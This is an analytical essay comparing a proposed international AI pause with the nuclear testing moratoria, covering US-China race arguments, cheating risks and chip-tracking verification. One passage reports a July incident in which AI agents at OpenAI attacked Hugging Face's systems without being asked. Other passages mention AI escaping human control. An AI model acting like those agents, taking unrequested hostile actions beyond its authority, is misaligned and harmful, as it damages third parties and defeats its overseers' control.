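AI developers are more willing to support limits on their work than nuclear weapons scientists were. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore urged President Carter not to give up testing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on pacing AI, and more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had signed it by September. But it takes little to endorse a slowdown that others must arrange.

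### Who gains, the leader or the follower?

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and plans to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey the rules and Chinese companies would not. "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage", they write. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said something similar in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, has warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

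Gan's model partly supports the worry about acting alone. In it, when the follower keeps racing, some safety rules that apply only to the leader make a catastrophe less likely in the leader's own country but more likely worldwide. These rules slow the leader late in the race, when both countries have very capable systems and the follower can catch up.

The sceptics' argument combines two claims that the testing record separates, that a halt benefits the side that is behind and that this side has more reason to end it. A follower gains from a halt only if it can carry on working. If it stops too, it stays behind, which is why Killian thought in 1958 that a halt would protect the American lead. The Soviet Union was behind and stopped testing for nearly three years. Being behind did not make the halt a good deal for Moscow, and it made the halt less stable by giving Moscow more reason than the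 United States to start testing again.

The charge of cheating deserves more weight for some activities than for others. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control treaties. Its record on testing was better. It openly broke its 1959 pledge, but it probably held no secret tests during the halt and probably kept to the 150-kiloton limit that Reagan accused it of violating. However, it secretly broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale. Biological work could go on inside ordinary-looking laboratories, and AI research is more like that work than like a bomb test. The 1972 biological weapons treaty is therefore the best precedent for the sceptics' case.

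Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and talent. Their policy has the advantage over an agreement that it doesn't need China's consent. But the United States would have to know where chips go and who uses them, and they describe the present controls as badly enforced. Better chip tracking would help both their policy and a verified halt.

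The Center for American Progress responds to the sceptics by arguing that the two governments need self-interest rather than trust. It says the Chinese Communist Party fears anything that could threaten its rule, including AI that escapes human control, and probably thinks such AI is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry. In a recent speech, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". Choussat and Khoja likewise argue that rogue AI or mass unemployment would hurt both countries, whichever one caused it.

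These are good reasons for Beijing to want American companies to slow down, but weaker reasons for it to slow its own, especially while it thinks it has them under control. In September the White House announced a small step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which was one of the measures the center had proposed. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, the year of the test ban, but the hotline did not oblige either of them to stop anything.

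Rivals matched testing halts most readily when they had just finished a series or had few new weapons to develop. Neither condition holds for AI. According to ABC News, independent evaluators found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. 2026 resembles 1985, when the United States refused to stop because it was still building a new generation of weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, which makes it a harder bargain than the halt of 1958. Whether a leader would gain from an AI halt is unknown because that depends on how well both sides could check that the follower had stopped.

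### Where the comparison fails

The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known by 1958. The main objection in *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* is that nuclear treaties came after the danger had been demonstrated, while a pause would have to come before superintelligence exists. The draft agreement's supporters recognize this difference. The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an existing threat, while the agreement aims to keep one from arising.

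The difference is smaller than it was. In the July incident at OpenAI, a group of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks that a more capable group with similar motives could have done catastrophic damage. The incident may turn an argument among specialists into a public one, as the Bravo test did for fallout. But the first moratorium began more than four years after Bravo, and Amodei is worried about systems that could exist within six to 12 months.

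Both sides also kept their nuclear weapons during the testing halts, which limited the harm to a country if its rival broke the halt. That country still had enough bombs to deter an attack, and even the enormous Soviet test series of 1961 did not give the Soviet Union superiority. Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage. If they are right, a country that kept to an AI pause would have no comparable protection against a rival that broke it.

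The biggest difference is the purpose of the halt. Halting nuclear tests was worthwhile in itself because it kept fallout out of the air and slowed the development of new weapons. An AI pause would mainly give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems, so it might succeed even if it eventually broke down. The first test moratorium lasted 34 months and the second 19. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, and a pause as long as either moratorium would provide about that much time. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and his group's own plan includes a five-year pause, which is longer than either moratorium lasted.
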